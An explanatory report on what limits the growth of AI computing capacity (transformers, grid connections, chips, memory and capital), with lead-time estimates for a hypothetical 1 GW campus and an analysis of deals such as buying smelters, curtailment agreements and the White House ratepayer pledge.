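# Physical limits on the growth of AI computing capacity, and what money can do about them

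## The parts an AI data centre needs and how long each takes

An AI data centre is a group of neighbouring buildings that house computers with specialised AI chips, along with the equipment that powers and cools them. Companies use these sites to train AI models and run them for customers. Epoch AI, a research group that measures the sites from satellite images and building permits, lists SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, as the largest. Its computers draw 1,246 megawatts (MW), roughly a ninth of New York City's peak electricity demand.

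Money for such sites is plentiful. The International Energy Agency (IEA) reported in *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* that five large technology companies had more than $400 billion of capital spending in 2025, and it expected that total to rise by 75% in 2026. Campbell Hutcheson studied the AI developer Anthropic's building programme in August 2026 and concluded that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to more computing capacity (listed in Epoch AI's *AI data centers*).

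A company can raise billions of dollars in weeks and then wait years for a transformer, the machine that changes the voltage of electricity on its way to the user. Gordon (2026), in *A Transformer Shortage Threatens the Age of Electricity*, found that American buyers now wait years for units they once received in months, and he expects the shortage to last through 2030. Transformers are a tiny part of a site's cost. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie, in *Making the connection* (2025), modelled a US-built transformer big enough for about 20 MW at a base price of $1.28 million. Fifty of those would carry 1,000 MW, or one gigawatt (GW), for about $64 million. A whole site of that size typically costs $30 billion, by the estimate in Epoch AI's *Methodology*. Real sites use fewer, larger units and change the voltage several times, but even five times $64 million would be about 1% of the budget.

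### From the power plant to the server rack

A power plant's generator typically produces electricity at 10,000 to 25,000 volts, which is too low for long-distance transmission. Raising the voltage tenfold delivers the same power with a tenth of the current, which cuts the heat lost in the line a hundredfold because that loss grows with the square of the current. A generator step-up transformer therefore raises the voltage to between 100,000 and several hundred thousand volts before the electricity enters the transmission line.

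The line ends at a substation, where transformers and switchgear (breakers and switches that connect, isolate and protect equipment) link it to local wires or to one large customer. A power transformer there lowers the voltage to tens of thousands of volts. The switchgear then divides the supply among the buildings and cuts off a faulty circuit before it damages the others. Smaller transformers beside each building, often on concrete pads, lower the voltage to the few hundred volts that the equipment inside can take.

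Computers also need continuous power. *Grid-Supporting Equipment Supply Chains Constrain the Feasible Pace of Power System Expansion* (Yao and Dvorkin, 2026) divides the work of all this machinery into transforming power, regulating its flow and conditioning it, which means keeping the waveform clean enough for sensitive equipment. In a data centre, the uninterruptible power supply does most of the conditioning. Its batteries and electronics also keep the computers running for the moments between a grid failure and the start of the backup generators, which usually burn diesel. Developers often install enough generators to run the whole site at full load, though Epoch AI finds that the largest AI sites increasingly install less backup capacity.

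The last part in the chain is the rack, a cabinet of servers. By 2027, a single advanced rack could have the same peak power demand as 65 households, according to an IEA projection in Eco-Business' *AI's energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions*. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* estimates that AI chips use about 40% of a site's power. The rest goes to other server parts, networking, cooling and conversion losses.

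No part of this chain can replace another. Yury Dvorkin told Newsweek that every unit of electricity passes through several transformers between producer and user (Trapnell, 2026, *US power grid faces looming crisis over energy roadblock*). A finished data centre cannot operate without them. Generating power on site removes the need for a long transmission line, but the site still needs switchgear and transformers. Almost all such sites eventually connect to the grid, so they need a substation too.

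### From the chip factory to the same rack

The processors come through a separate supply chain, which begins in a fab, a factory that makes chips on silicon wafers inside a cleanroom. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the advanced AI processors, printing their circuits with machines from the Dutch firm ASML. Other companies make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and supply data fast enough to keep it from sitting idle. Advanced packaging then joins the processor and memory into one unit; TSMC calls its version CoWoS. Server makers mount these units on boards with ordinary processors and network links, then install the boards in racks.

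A shortage at any of these steps delays the final product. Manufacturers cannot finish packaging a processor without its memory stacks, and spare packaging lines do not help if wafers run short. The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) lists memory and advanced packaging among the bottlenecks, along with gas turbines, transformers, grid connections and new transmission lines.

The time needed to get chips depends on the size of the order. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates lead times for several order sizes, measured from planning a project to using its results. Buying tens of thousands of graphics processors (GPUs, the most common AI chips) took about half a year. An order so large that a chip factory must add machines takes about two years, because the machines alone take 12 to 18 months to arrive. A new cutting-edge factory takes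 four to five years. In the rest of the discussion, lead time means the time from a firm order to delivery.

### Power, energy and the peak hour

A watt measures power, the rate at which a device uses electricity. Energy is power multiplied by time, so a 1 GW site running at full power uses one gigawatt-hour (GWh) in an hour and 8,760 GWh, or 8.76 terawatt-hours (TWh), in a year.

Comparisons between data centres and homes can seem to conflict because some use a household's average power draw and others use its peak. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) equates 1 GW with the use of around a million American homes. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026) equates the 1.2 GW Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, with only 313,000 homes. The first figure implies about 1 kilowatt per household, close to average use over the whole day. The second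 implies nearly 4 kilowatts, which is what a household draws at peak load, when air conditioners and ovens run together.

Grid operators have to plan for that higher number. Supply must match demand at every moment and storage is still limited, so they build enough plants, lines and substations for the few hours a year when demand is highest. Much of this equipment sits idle the rest of the year. Works in Progress reports that in 2024, 42% of the capacity on the main Texas grid went unused half the time. When a large new customer applies for a connection, the operator simulates power flows at peak load and requires upgrades wherever a line or transformer would overload. A region can therefore have plenty of energy over the year but no room for a data centre, which runs day and night and so adds most of its load to peak demand.

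A site's size is usually given as either IT capacity, which is the power available to the computers, or facility power, which adds cooling and losses and is 20 to 50% higher. Epoch AI's 99 tracked sites had 15.7 GW of IT capacity and 20.4 GW of facility power in late November 2026. Epoch AI estimates that its database covers 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a range of 30 to 79%. If the remaining sites use the same amount of power per unit of computing, the world total is about 44 GW of facility power, with a range of 26 to 68 GW. The bottom of that range is unlikely, because Epoch AI had already estimated about 30 GW for the end of 2025 by counting chips sold.

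These figures are all capacities. Average consumption is typically 60 to 80% of capacity, which would make the present worldwide draw roughly 27 to 35 GW. Energy statistics give a rough check. AI-focused data centres used 155 TWh in 2025, an average of 18 GW, according to the IEA data in Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use*. That is well under the 30 GW of capacity at the year's end, as expected, because chips sit idle part of the time and many arrived only in the autumn.

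### Working capacity and waiting time

Two pieces of arithmetic recur in every argument about the build-out. The first gives the capacity a site can actually use:

**working capacity = the smallest of (MW of power, MW of finished building, MW of installed chips)**

All three figures must be on the same basis, which here is IT capacity. A site with power for 700 MW, halls for 400 MW and chips for 900 MW works at 400 MW, and any more chips would sit unused. Power was the limit for xAI, now part of SpaceX, in Memphis in 2024. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) recounts that xAI brought a 140 MW data centre online there in 122 days. The site could reportedly draw only 8 MW from the grid at first, enough to run about 6% of the data centre. xAI installed 422 MW of gas turbines on the site, after which power was no longer the limit.

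The second formula estimates how long a new order waits:

**waiting time ≈ backlog ÷ yearly output**

A manufacturer's backlog is the orders it has accepted but not yet delivered. If a factory has 300 transformers on order and builds 100 a year, a new customer waits about three years. If the factory raises output by 20% each year, it clears those orders in a little over two and a half years. If output stays flat and 130 new orders arrive each year, the backlog grows by 30 a year and the wait lengthens by about four months a year.

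The formula also shows that money shortens the queue as a whole only if it raises yearly output. If a customer pays to move one machine from the back of that three-year queue to the front, the wait for that machine almost vanishes. But the factory still builds 100 machines a year, so each of the 300 orders now behind it is delayed by about four days.

The formula gives only a rough estimate. It leaves out the time to build the machine once its turn comes, and it overstates the wait when many orders are speculative. Developers eventually withdrew 72% of the requests they had submitted since 2000 to connect to American grids, so a queue of applications is a poor guide to the work that grid operators will have to do.

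### A one-gigawatt campus ordered in December 2026

Suppose a developer wants 1 GW of facility power in the United States. At a typical overhead of 30%, about 770 MW is left for the computers. With the same ratio of chips to power as Colossus 2, the data centre would hold the equivalent of about 900,000 Nvidia H100s, the GPU usually used for such comparisons. The developer orders everything on the same day in early December 2026, with no reserved factory slots and no existing place in any queue.

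Most of the wait times for electrical equipment come from Wood Mackenzie's survey. It dates from the second quarter of 2025, and waits for the biggest units may be longer now. Analysts at the consultancy PwC, cited in pv magazine (2026), put the wait for high-capacity transformers at up to four years. The waits for memory and gas turbines come from a newsletter summary of the IEA's 2026 report, *The IEA Weighs in*. The times for the building and the grid connection come from Electrical Contractor's *How long does it take to power a data center*, which draws on an outlook by the property firm JLL. Epoch AI allows another 150 days after the roof is finished to fit out the halls and install racks before the data centre first operates.

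| Part | Typical wait | Ready by | Figure from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wire and cable | 14 weeks | March 2027 | Wood Mackenzie |
| AI processors, if existing output suffices | about 6 months | June 2027 | Epoch AI |
| Switchgear | 44 weeks | October 2027 | Wood Mackenzie |
| Transformers beside the buildings | 46 weeks | October 2027 | Wood Mackenzie |
| High-end memory | 1–2 years | December 2027 to December 2028 | *The IEA Weighs in* |
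| AI processors, if a fab must add machines | about 2 years | December 2028 | Epoch AI |
| Building shell and fit-out | 23–29 months | November 2028 to May 2029 | Electrical Contractor, Epoch AI |
| Power transformer for the substation | 128 weeks | May 2029 | Wood Mackenzie |
| **Grid connection, from request to delivered power** | **about 4 years** | **December 2030** | Electrical Contractor |
| *Alternative to the grid:* step-up transformer for an on-site plant | 143 weeks | September 2029 | Wood Mackenzie |
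| *Alternative to the grid:* new gas turbines | 5 years | December 2031 | *The IEA Weighs in* |

The waits run in parallel, so adding them up would overstate the total time. The four years for the grid connection already include the utility's studies, equipment purchases, construction of the lines and substation, and regulatory approval. The campus opens in December 2030, when the slowest item it needs arrives.

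Halving any wait other than the one for the grid connection would not change that date. Chips that arrived in one year instead of two would sit in storage until the end of 2030, losing value as newer models came out. A building finished in twelve months would stand empty for three years. Halving the grid wait would bring the connection forward two years to December 2028, but the campus would still have to wait until May 2029 for its power transformer and possibly its halls. If the transformer takes PwC's figure of four years, a faster grid connection would not bring the date forward.

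Planning around each part's average delivery time also underestimates how long a site will take to open. Suppose a site needs two parts, and each independently has an equal chance of taking two or four years, for an average of three. There is a three in four chance that at least one takes four years, so the average wait for both is three and a half years. The underestimate is larger with nine or ten parts.

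Yet some developers are much faster than the 2030 date suggests. Epoch AI's tracked sites took, or are projected to take, between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach 1 GW, and the largest sites go from empty land to first operation in under two years. Part of the difference is that Epoch AI counts from the first visible land clearing, whereas the four-year figure counts from the first request to the utility, which a developer may file long before clearing begins. Campuses also open in phases, so a site can run its first few hundred megawatts while the utility is still building the connection for the rest. Finally, Epoch AI's sample is selective. It includes a planned site only once construction has begun and completion looks likely, so it leaves out most projects still in a queue for power.

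## Four views on what limits the build-out

A developer who orders a 1 GW campus today and waits for the grid can expect to open it around December 2030, but xAI had its first Memphis data centre running in 122 days. Analysts disagree about which case is the better guide to the next few years. Some expect electrical equipment and grid connections to limit the pace of construction no matter how much AI companies offer to pay. Others think companies can pay to avoid waiting for the grid. A third group expects chips to run out before power does, and a fourth expects the money to run out.

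### Equipment and grid connections set the pace

Yury Dvorkin, who studies power systems at Johns Hopkins University, accepts that rich buyers will get the transformers they need. "Transformers will first be delivered to whoever can pay the highest premium," he says in Tuddenham (2026), *JPMorgan pegs the U.S. grid fix at $1 trillion*. He expects utilities to compete with data centres for the same units and doubts that a small utility can outbid a technology company. On this view, paying a premium affects who gets a transformer but does not increase the number available.

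Gordon, of the Carnegie Endowment, explains why high prices are slow to increase the supply of transformers. Manufacturers need specialised materials and skilled manual workers, and each utility orders equipment to its own specifications, so a factory cannot easily make long runs of one design. Only one American company makes the electrical steel for the cores. A data centre cannot remove these obstacles within a year by bidding more.

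Given more time, money could remove some of these limits. Gordon recommends tax credits for transformer factories, training partnerships, and government purchases that keep electrical steel production going. He also wants data centre companies to pay higher electricity rates and a tax on their consumption. Premiums also give manufacturers a reason to expand, and Gordon reports that new capacity is on the way. He still expects the shortage to last through 2030, because the extra factories and workers will arrive too late to end it sooner.

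A place on the grid is harder to buy than a transformer. American grid operators mostly study new power plants in the order in which they applied, so a developer cannot outbid the applicants ahead of it. Works in Progress reports that the median plant waited less than 20 months for a connection in 2005 and 55 months in 2023. Large customers also face delays, even after they have signed an agreement. *US Grid Constraints* (Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues, 2026) describes utilities that promise a site 500 MW for 2027 and later move the date to 2029 because the transformers, high-voltage breakers or network upgrades are not available sooner. The developer may have committed a billion dollars by then, and the utility often owes no penalty.

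In *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, calls electricity supply the "most acutely binding constraint" on American computing capacity, ahead of chips and data.

### Money buys speed

Anson Ho, Yafah Edelman, Josh You and Jean-Stanislas Denain took the other side in December 2025, in an essay for Epoch AI called *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* They argued that power is less of a bottleneck than most people think. Ostrovsky made much the same case for Epoch AI in July 2026, and his version has these steps:

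1. If present trends continue, American AI data centres could need 100 GW by 2030. That is a great deal of power: all of American industry used an average of 120 GW in 2025.
2. American electricity generation has barely grown for decades, but neither has demand. After inflation, the price of electricity stayed between roughly 15 and 20 cents per kilowatt-hour from 2000 to 2024. If suppliers had been struggling to keep up, the price should have climbed. The flat record therefore reveals little about how fast they could build.
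3. Energy costs little next to computer hardware. An operator who can afford the chips can probably afford the power, even at an unusually high price.
4. A high price opens up quicker sources. Developers can install gas turbines on site, as xAI did, or build solar plants with batteries, although today's batteries run down after a few hours. They can also use the spare room on the existing grid. If data centres cut their yearly consumption by 0.25%, by partly shutting down when the grid is busiest, the grid could find room for 76 GW.
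5. No single power plant has to carry the load. The largest in the United States has a capacity of about 7 GW, and training one frontier model could take 10 GW by the end of the decade, but companies could link several data centres with fibre-optic cable and train across them.

The third step matters most, and rough arithmetic supports it. Axios' *When (any) price is right* (2026) cites a McKinsey estimate that power makes up at most 7.6% of a data centre's capital spending. On a $30 billion site that is about $2.3 billion, so paying three times as much for power would raise the total budget by about 15%.

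Electricity bills are similarly small. A 1 GW site that draws 70% of its capacity on average uses about 6.1 TWh a year. At 15 to 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, which is more than large industrial customers usually pay, that costs $0.9 billion to $1.2 billion. Ontiveros and colleagues estimate that an AI developer can earn tens of billions of dollars a year in revenue from a gigawatt. If revenue were only $10 billion, the developer would still have $4 billion before wages and interest, after subtracting $5 billion for a sixth of the site's cost (assuming the site lasts six years) and $1 billion for electricity. A developer who pays double for electricity to open a year early spends an extra $1 billion to earn that $4 billion.

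Analysts who expect the grid to fall short can still hold this view. Levitt and Giuffre, at the financial data company S&P Global, expect data centres to need more power than American grids can generate and carry, and conclude that buyers will pay a premium for power that arrives quickly and does not depend on the grid. Ontiveros and colleagues calculate that American grids will run out of spare firm capacity by 2027, and they expect on-site plants to power more than half of new data centres from 2028.

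The argument holds only if at least one quick source of power avoids the shortages that affect the grid. Dean Ball writes in Hyperdimensional's *Out of Thin Air* that transmission lines, transformers and gas turbines are all in very short supply, and that these shortages will not fully end within a few years. He puts his hopes in flexible demand, since cutting a data centre's use at peak hours requires much less new equipment. Ostrovsky is more cautious, noting that data centres would already be doing partial shutdowns if they were easy.

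### Chips run out before power does

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks chips and data centres, concluded in March 2026 that the main shortage had moved to chips, after earlier years in which advanced packaging and data centre power held the industry back. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) argues that hyperscalers, the few companies that run data centres at the largest scale, would spend even more if they could get the processors and memory.

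The shortage of processors comes partly from bad timing. In 2026 all the main families of AI processor were moving to N3, a TSMC manufacturing process previously used mostly for phones and personal computers. TSMC was not ready for them, because its capital spending did not pass its previous peak until 2025, although the AI boom began in late 2022. It has no cleanroom space for more machines, so it has to build that space first. Chiam and colleagues expected TSMC to fall short of demand for another two years. In the meantime, one customer can get more wafers only if another gives some up.

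Memory makers' factories are also full. High-bandwidth memory, which AI chips use, used to be much more profitable than ordinary memory, but ordinary memory prices have risen so much that the profit margins are now similar. AI companies would therefore probably have to offer more to get memory makers to switch production lines to high-bandwidth memory.

As in the transformer market, money thus lets AI companies take supply from other buyers, but the supply left to take is shrinking quickly. Chiam and colleagues expected AI to use just under 60% of N3 output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. Once phone and computer makers give up nearly all their share, AI companies can grow only as fast as TSMC adds capacity.

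Dylan Patel, who founded SemiAnalysis, looked further ahead in an interview that month. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Dylan Patel* lists his three bottlenecks as logic (the processors), memory and power. A set of notes on the conversation, *Dylan Patel* (2026), records his view that the power bottleneck can be solved because many types of supplier can provide generators. He expects the final limit by 2030 to be ASML's most advanced machines for printing circuits. ASML makes about 70 a year and may reach 100 by 2030. Patel estimates that a gigawatt of AI chips takes about 3.5 of these machines. Since each machine works for years, 70 new ones would raise the world's yearly output of AI chips by about 20 GW if they made nothing else.

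Some of the evidence for a chip shortage could equally point to a power shortage. Chiam and colleagues point out that rental prices were rising even for Nvidia's Hopper chips, which were almost two generations old. An old chip that already has power becomes more valuable when new chips are scarce, but also when there is no power for new chips. Patel's ranking assumes that developers can avoid relying on the grid by buying on-site power plants. If those plants arrive late, power becomes the limit again and chips pile up in warehouses.

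### Capital runs out first

"Capital, Not Compute, is the Real AI Bottleneck", a sponsored article in The Information, is based on a panel of executives from Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda. All three companies rent out AI computers and have to raise money to buy them, so they have an interest in the subject. The article cites an estimate by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that a gigawatt can cost as much as $50 billion, and a McKinsey projection that demand could reach 156 GW by 2030. By the article's estimate, the total investment could approach $7 trillion.

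Charles Fisher of Lambda, who used to raise money for cable companies, said lenders hesitate to finance GPUs for two reasons. A cable network lasts for decades, while accountants write off a GPU over about six years. Many lenders also believe that a few very large customers account for most of the demand. Fisher thinks they are wrong on both points.

The executives' own remarks describe a narrower problem than the headline does, a shortage of money for companies without the right contracts rather than for the whole industry. Nick Robbins of CoreWeave said capital markets will always fund construction backed by contracts with creditworthy customers. Fisher called the difficulty "less of a capital problem and more of a choreography problem", since a data centre takes years to build and customers turn up much faster.

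The broader version of the argument is about revenue. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) explains that AI developers have to buy computing capacity before they know how much their customers will want. Buying too much ruins their margins, and buying too little drives customers to rivals. Each new customer also adds to the computing bill. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on the AI buildout* estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic accounted for about $100 billion of capital spending in 2025, most of it by Amazon and Microsoft on their behalf, against expected revenue of $20 billion. It still considered revenue above $400 billion a year plausible by the end of the decade. Epsilon Theory (2025), a more sceptical newsletter, pointed to a JPMorgan chart of how the world would pay for the build-out, which assigned $1.4 trillion to a category combining private credit and government money. If lenders lose confidence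 that the revenue will come, construction could stop while factories still have equipment to sell.

Compound growth makes this argument stronger each year. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic was spending on computing at a rate of nearly $40 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026, and that rate was quadrupling every year. At that pace it would reach $160 billion in late 2027, $640 billion in late 2028 and about $2.6 trillion in late 2029. For comparison, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projects capital spending of $770 billion for all the hyperscalers together in 2026. Investors have been generous so far, but at some point they will refuse to fund such growth.

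Lenders have put up nearly $50 billion for Anthropic's build-out, much of it backed by Broadcom and Google, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026). Demand also looks strong. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that demand for tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, grows about tenfold a year, while the capacity to process them grows 3.4-fold. Those figures are very uncertain. They also count free services such as Google's search summaries, so the revenue that repays loans can grow much more slowly than token demand.

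### Different buyers, years and places

Several of these claims can be true at once, because they concern different things. Dvorkin discusses the whole country's supply of transformers, while Epoch AI mostly discusses what a rich buyer can obtain. Suppose manufacturers deliver 1,000 large transformers in a year, and AI developers want 300 but would get only 200 at ordinary prices. If they pay more, they get all 300 and other customers get 100 fewer. The shortage then hasn't held back AI, but the country is as short of transformers as before. If AI developers want 1,200, outbidding other customers can get them at most 1,000, and beyond that they can only outbid one another.

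A limit on one firm therefore becomes a limit on all of them as AI's share of a market grows. AI uses only a few percent of American electricity, so in principle it has a lot of room to outbid other users. It already takes most of TSMC's N3 wafers, so it has little room to outbid others for those. Transformers probably lie in between. The relevant figure is AI's share of new transformers, which is bound to be higher than its share of electricity while data centres are the fastest-growing customers.

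Likewise, a single AI company can expand faster than the industry as a whole. Epoch AI estimates that the five frontier developers with the most resources probably use less than half of the world's AI computing capacity. A developer with a tenth of the total could double its capacity by renting another tenth, without any new chips being made. The industry cannot grow this way. Its capital spending is already approaching $1 trillion a year, and Epoch AI argues that a much faster expansion would require dramatic economic changes. So Anthropic's fourfold annual growth in spending is a poor guide to how fast the world's computing capacity can grow.

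The views also cover different years. Chiam and colleagues were describing 2026 and 2027, when they expected TSMC to be waiting for cleanrooms. A developer opening a site in those years ordered its transformers long ago, so it may well be short of chips instead. The shortage Gordon describes runs through 2030 and matters more for sites that developers are planning now. The Epoch AI writers ask whether the United States can power its data centres by 2030, which leaves several years for new power plants to open. They could be right about 2030 even if many sites wait for power in 2027. If spending keeps multiplying, capital is most likely to run short late in the decade.

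Location matters mainly when the shortage is of electricity. A developer who cannot get electricity in one state can build in another, or abroad, so a shortage on American grids may move data centres without reducing the number of chips in use worldwide. Moving does not help a company that is short of chips, because TSMC supplies every country from the same factories. CSIS was concerned with American dominance in AI, which depends on where the data centres are. Someone forecasting the world's total computing capacity should give more weight to the chip factories.

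### The questions of fact

Some disagreements remain even when everyone is talking about the same buyers, years and places. They come down to facts that can be checked:

- When buyers pay more for transformers and switchgear, how much does yearly output rise, and how many years does it take? Dvorkin and Gordon's position weakens if new factories end the shortage well before 2030.
- Can manufacturers of turbines, engines, fuel cells and batteries supply tens of gigawatts a year for on-site plants, or will those plants wait for the same scarce equipment as the grid?
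- Will utilities connect data centres sooner in return for shutdowns at peak hours? A cut of 0.25% equals about 22 hours of a site's average consumption each year, which is cheap if it saves several years of waiting.
- Do finished, powered halls stand empty for lack of chips, or do chips sit in storage for lack of powered halls? Widespread cases of the first would support SemiAnalysis, and of the second would support Dvorkin and Gordon.
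- How quickly can TSMC, the memory makers and ASML expand once AI has taken most of the capacity that phones and computers used?
- Will AI revenue grow fast enough to repay the loans, and will lenders keep funding companies whose customers have weak credit?

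## What contracts, guarantees and payments can free up

An AI company with money to spare can pay a factory to close, compensate households for higher bills, accept power cuts in return for an earlier connection, or fund a new power plant. These deals can change who uses the existing power, who bears the cost of a shortage, and whether new capacity is added. Only the last of these increases the total supply, but gaining access to existing power can be worth billions to the company.

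### Four payments in one region

Suppose a region has 100 GW of firm capacity, meaning generating capacity the grid operator can count on when demand is highest. Demand peaks at 95 GW, and the operator must hold another 5 GW in reserve in case plants fail, so there is no spare capacity. A developer then asks to connect a 2 GW data centre that runs day and night. Peak demand would rise to 97 GW and, with the reserve, the region would need 102 GW.

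The developer could buy and close a smelter that draws 1 GW around the clock. Everyone else's peak would fall to 94 GW, which would leave room for 1 GW of the data centre's demand. The region would still have 100 GW of capacity, and the other half of the data centre would have no supply.

Alternatively, the developer could promise to cover any increase in its neighbours' electricity bills. The neighbours would lose no money, but they would use as much electricity as before and the region would still be 2 GW short. If the developer refunds every extra cent per kilowatt-hour, higher prices no longer give households a reason to use less, which might make the shortage slightly worse. A payment that doesn't depend on how much they use avoids this.

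Agreeing to switch off can free up capacity because demand rarely comes close to its peak. Suppose existing demand exceeds 93 GW for 40 hours a year, or about 0.5% of the time. In every other hour, the region can serve the whole data centre without touching its reserve. A developer who agrees to shut down for those 40 hours can connect without a new power plant, although the site still needs its own substation and lines. The developer gives up 80 GWh of a possible 17,520 GWh a year. Often the site need not shut down completely, because there is still room for 1 GW when existing demand is 94 GW. If the average cut is half the site's load, the loss is 40 GWh, or 0.23% of the year's energy.

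Finally, the developer could pay for a 2 GW power plant, which would raise firm capacity to 102 GW, but only once it is running. Ontiveros and colleagues estimate that a new gas plant takes four years or more to develop, even on optimistic assumptions.

| Payment | Firm capacity | Data centre load served at the peak | Data centre load served in other hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy and close a 1 GW smelter | 100 GW | 1 GW | up to 2 GW, if the operator allows a part-time connection |
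| Cover neighbours' bills | 100 GW | none | none, without a further agreement |
| Switch off in the 40 tightest hours | 100 GW | none | 2 GW |
| Pay for a 2 GW plant | 102 GW once built | none until then, 2 GW after | none until then, 2 GW after |

A rich developer would probably combine them, running the first gigawatt on the smelter's supply and the second as an interruptible load while builders finish the plant. The interruptions would cost far less than waiting. At $10 billion of revenue a year from each gigawatt, the low figure used earlier, a 2 GW site earns about $2.3 million an hour. Forty hours without power would cost it $91 million, while a year's delay would cost it $20 billion.

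### Buying a smelter or a bitcoin mine

Smelters and bitcoin mines are natural candidates to give up their grid connections for payment, because they use a lot of electricity and earn little from each unit. A tonne of aluminium takes about 15 megawatt-hours (MWh) to make, so at $3,000 a tonne a smelter's sales come to $200 per MWh. An AI site that earns $10 billion a year from a gigawatt of capacity, and draws 70% of that capacity on average, takes in about $1,600 per MWh. Its owner can therefore offer far more for a grid connection than a smelter can earn from one.

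Several companies have already made this kind of deal. In 2024, the bitcoin miner Core Scientific began converting its mines to rent them to the AI cloud company CoreWeave, under contracts that grew to about 590 MW. CoreWeave then offered roughly $9 billion in shares for Core Scientific, but Core Scientific's shareholders voted the offer down in October 2025. Amazon's cloud division leases the Black Pearl site in Texas from Cipher, another company that started in bitcoin. At Rockdale, also in Texas, bitcoin miners moved onto the site of an aluminium smelter that had closed in 2008 and used its grid connection.

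The main attraction of a large industrial site is its grid connection, which includes a high-voltage line, a working substation and an agreement with the utility for several hundred megawatts. If the developer of the 1 GW campus ordered in December 2026 bought a smelter with a connection that size, it would no longer have to wait for the grid or the substation transformer. The chips and the building would then take the longest, so the campus could open between December 2028 and May 2029, around a year and a half to two years sooner. The developer also wouldn't take a transformer from another buyer or delay anyone else waiting for a connection.

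There are too few of these sites to meet the industry's growth for long. The US Energy Information Administration estimated in 2024 that cryptocurrency mining used between 0.6% and 2.3% of American electricity, or an average of roughly 3 to 10 GW. American aluminium smelters made less than 700,000 tonnes that year, which implies a draw of little more than 1 GW. Together they use about 4 to 12 GW, some of which AI companies have already taken. Ontiveros and colleagues expect American data centres to grow by 21 GW in 2026. Buying every smelter and cryptocurrency mine in the country would cover two to seven months of growth at that pace.

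Replacing a bitcoin mine with a data centre can also leave a grid with less spare capacity at peak demand. On the main Texas grid, large customers pay for transmission according to how much power they draw in four 15-minute intervals of highest demand between June and September. Miners can easily switch off in those intervals, and many do. If a 500 MW data centre that never switches off replaces a 500 MW mine that draws nothing at the peak, yearly consumption hardly changes but peak demand rises by 500 MW. Replacing a smelter adds less to peak demand, because smelters normally run all the time.

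The best case is when a developer revives an idle substation, because no other customer loses its connection. The electricity still has to be generated, but the region gains the use of a transformer and a line that it would otherwise have waited years for.

### Contracts with plants that already run

Developers can also sign contracts for the output of existing power plants. Ontiveros and colleagues list about 2,885 MW of data centres planned beside plants that already run on the main Texas grid. The largest is a 1,200 MW Amazon site next to the Comanche Peak nuclear plant. Amazon has a 20-year contract for the power and will be drawing the full amount by 2032.

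Such a contract gives Amazon a reliable supply, but the reactors were already supplying Texas, so other plants must replace whatever power they send to Amazon next door. If a plant would have closed without the contract, however, the payment preserves firm capacity that the grid would have lost. This has nearly the same effect as building a plant, and it works immediately.

The Freestone gas plant, also in Texas, can generate 1,099 MW. The data centre company CyrusOne has contracted for 380 MW beside it, with an option on another 380 MW. If CyrusOne takes up the option, 339 MW of the plant's output will be left for other customers when the plant and the 760 MW campus both run at full capacity. Texas would have the same generating capacity as before, but other customers could count on 760 MW less of it.

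Texas regulators can limit the loss. When a new large customer wants to share a meter with a plant that was operating before September 2025, the grid operator, ERCOT, has 120 days to assess the effect on the system, including that of withdrawing the plant's capacity. The state's utility commission can then approve the arrangement, refuse it or attach conditions. It can require the data centre to use less power in an emergency, or the plant to make capacity available to the grid when supplies are tight. Under the strictest version of the second condition, all 1,099 MW of Freestone would return to the grid when supplies were tightest, and the data centre would bear the shortage.

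Developers who bring new power plants avoid this review because those plants were never supplying anyone else. They have trouble getting turbines, however, and some pay fees to reserve a place in a factory's schedule.

### Promises to cover other people's costs

On 4 March 2026 Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI became the first to sign an agreement with the White House on who should pay for data centres' power (Power Magazine, *Hyperscalers Sign White House Pledge to Fund Data Center Power, Grid Upgrades*). The government has since extended the agreement to governors, utilities and developers, and it now includes more than 300 organisations (White House, *Ratepayer Protection Pledge*).

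The original text, the White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026), has five commitments, and they do quite different things:

- **New supply.** Companies will build, bring or buy the generation they need, from "new or otherwise additive power plants". This is the commitment that would add capacity.
- **Wires.** Companies will pay for all the grid upgrades their sites require. Their money decides who bears the cost, and it can add lines and substations once manufacturers deliver the equipment.
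- **Payment regardless of use.** Companies will negotiate separate electricity rates and pay for the power and infrastructure built for them even if they never use it. This protects households from paying for a plant whose intended customer has left.
- **Local jobs.** Companies will hire and train people near their sites.
- **Emergencies.** Companies will offer their backup generators "whenever possible" when the grid runs short. That would add supply in the hours that matter, at sites that have generators.

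The pledge sets no dates, megawatt totals or penalties. A company could keep its promise of new supply with a power plant that opens in 2031 for a data centre that opens in 2028, which would leave the region short of power for three years.

In the accompanying *Ratepayer Protection Pledge Proclamation* (White House, 2026), the companies go further than the five commitments and guarantee that their energy needs "will not increase household electricity costs". Paying for their own plants and wires would not be enough to meet that guarantee, because when a region buys capacity at a single price, a new customer raises the price for everyone. In the example region, suppose the data centre pushed the price of capacity up by $100 per megawatt per day. The customers who make up the other 95 GW of demand would then pay about $3.5 billion a year more, even if the data centre paid its own bill in full.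 To cover their losses, the developer would have to pay that $3.5 billion as well.

Anthropic promised something closer to that kind of indemnity in February 2026, when it said it would cover the increases in consumers' electricity prices that its data centres cause. A 2 GW site with $20 billion of revenue could afford even the $3.5 billion. The money would settle a real grievance and might persuade a local government to allow a site it would otherwise have blocked, but it would not reduce the region's power shortage.

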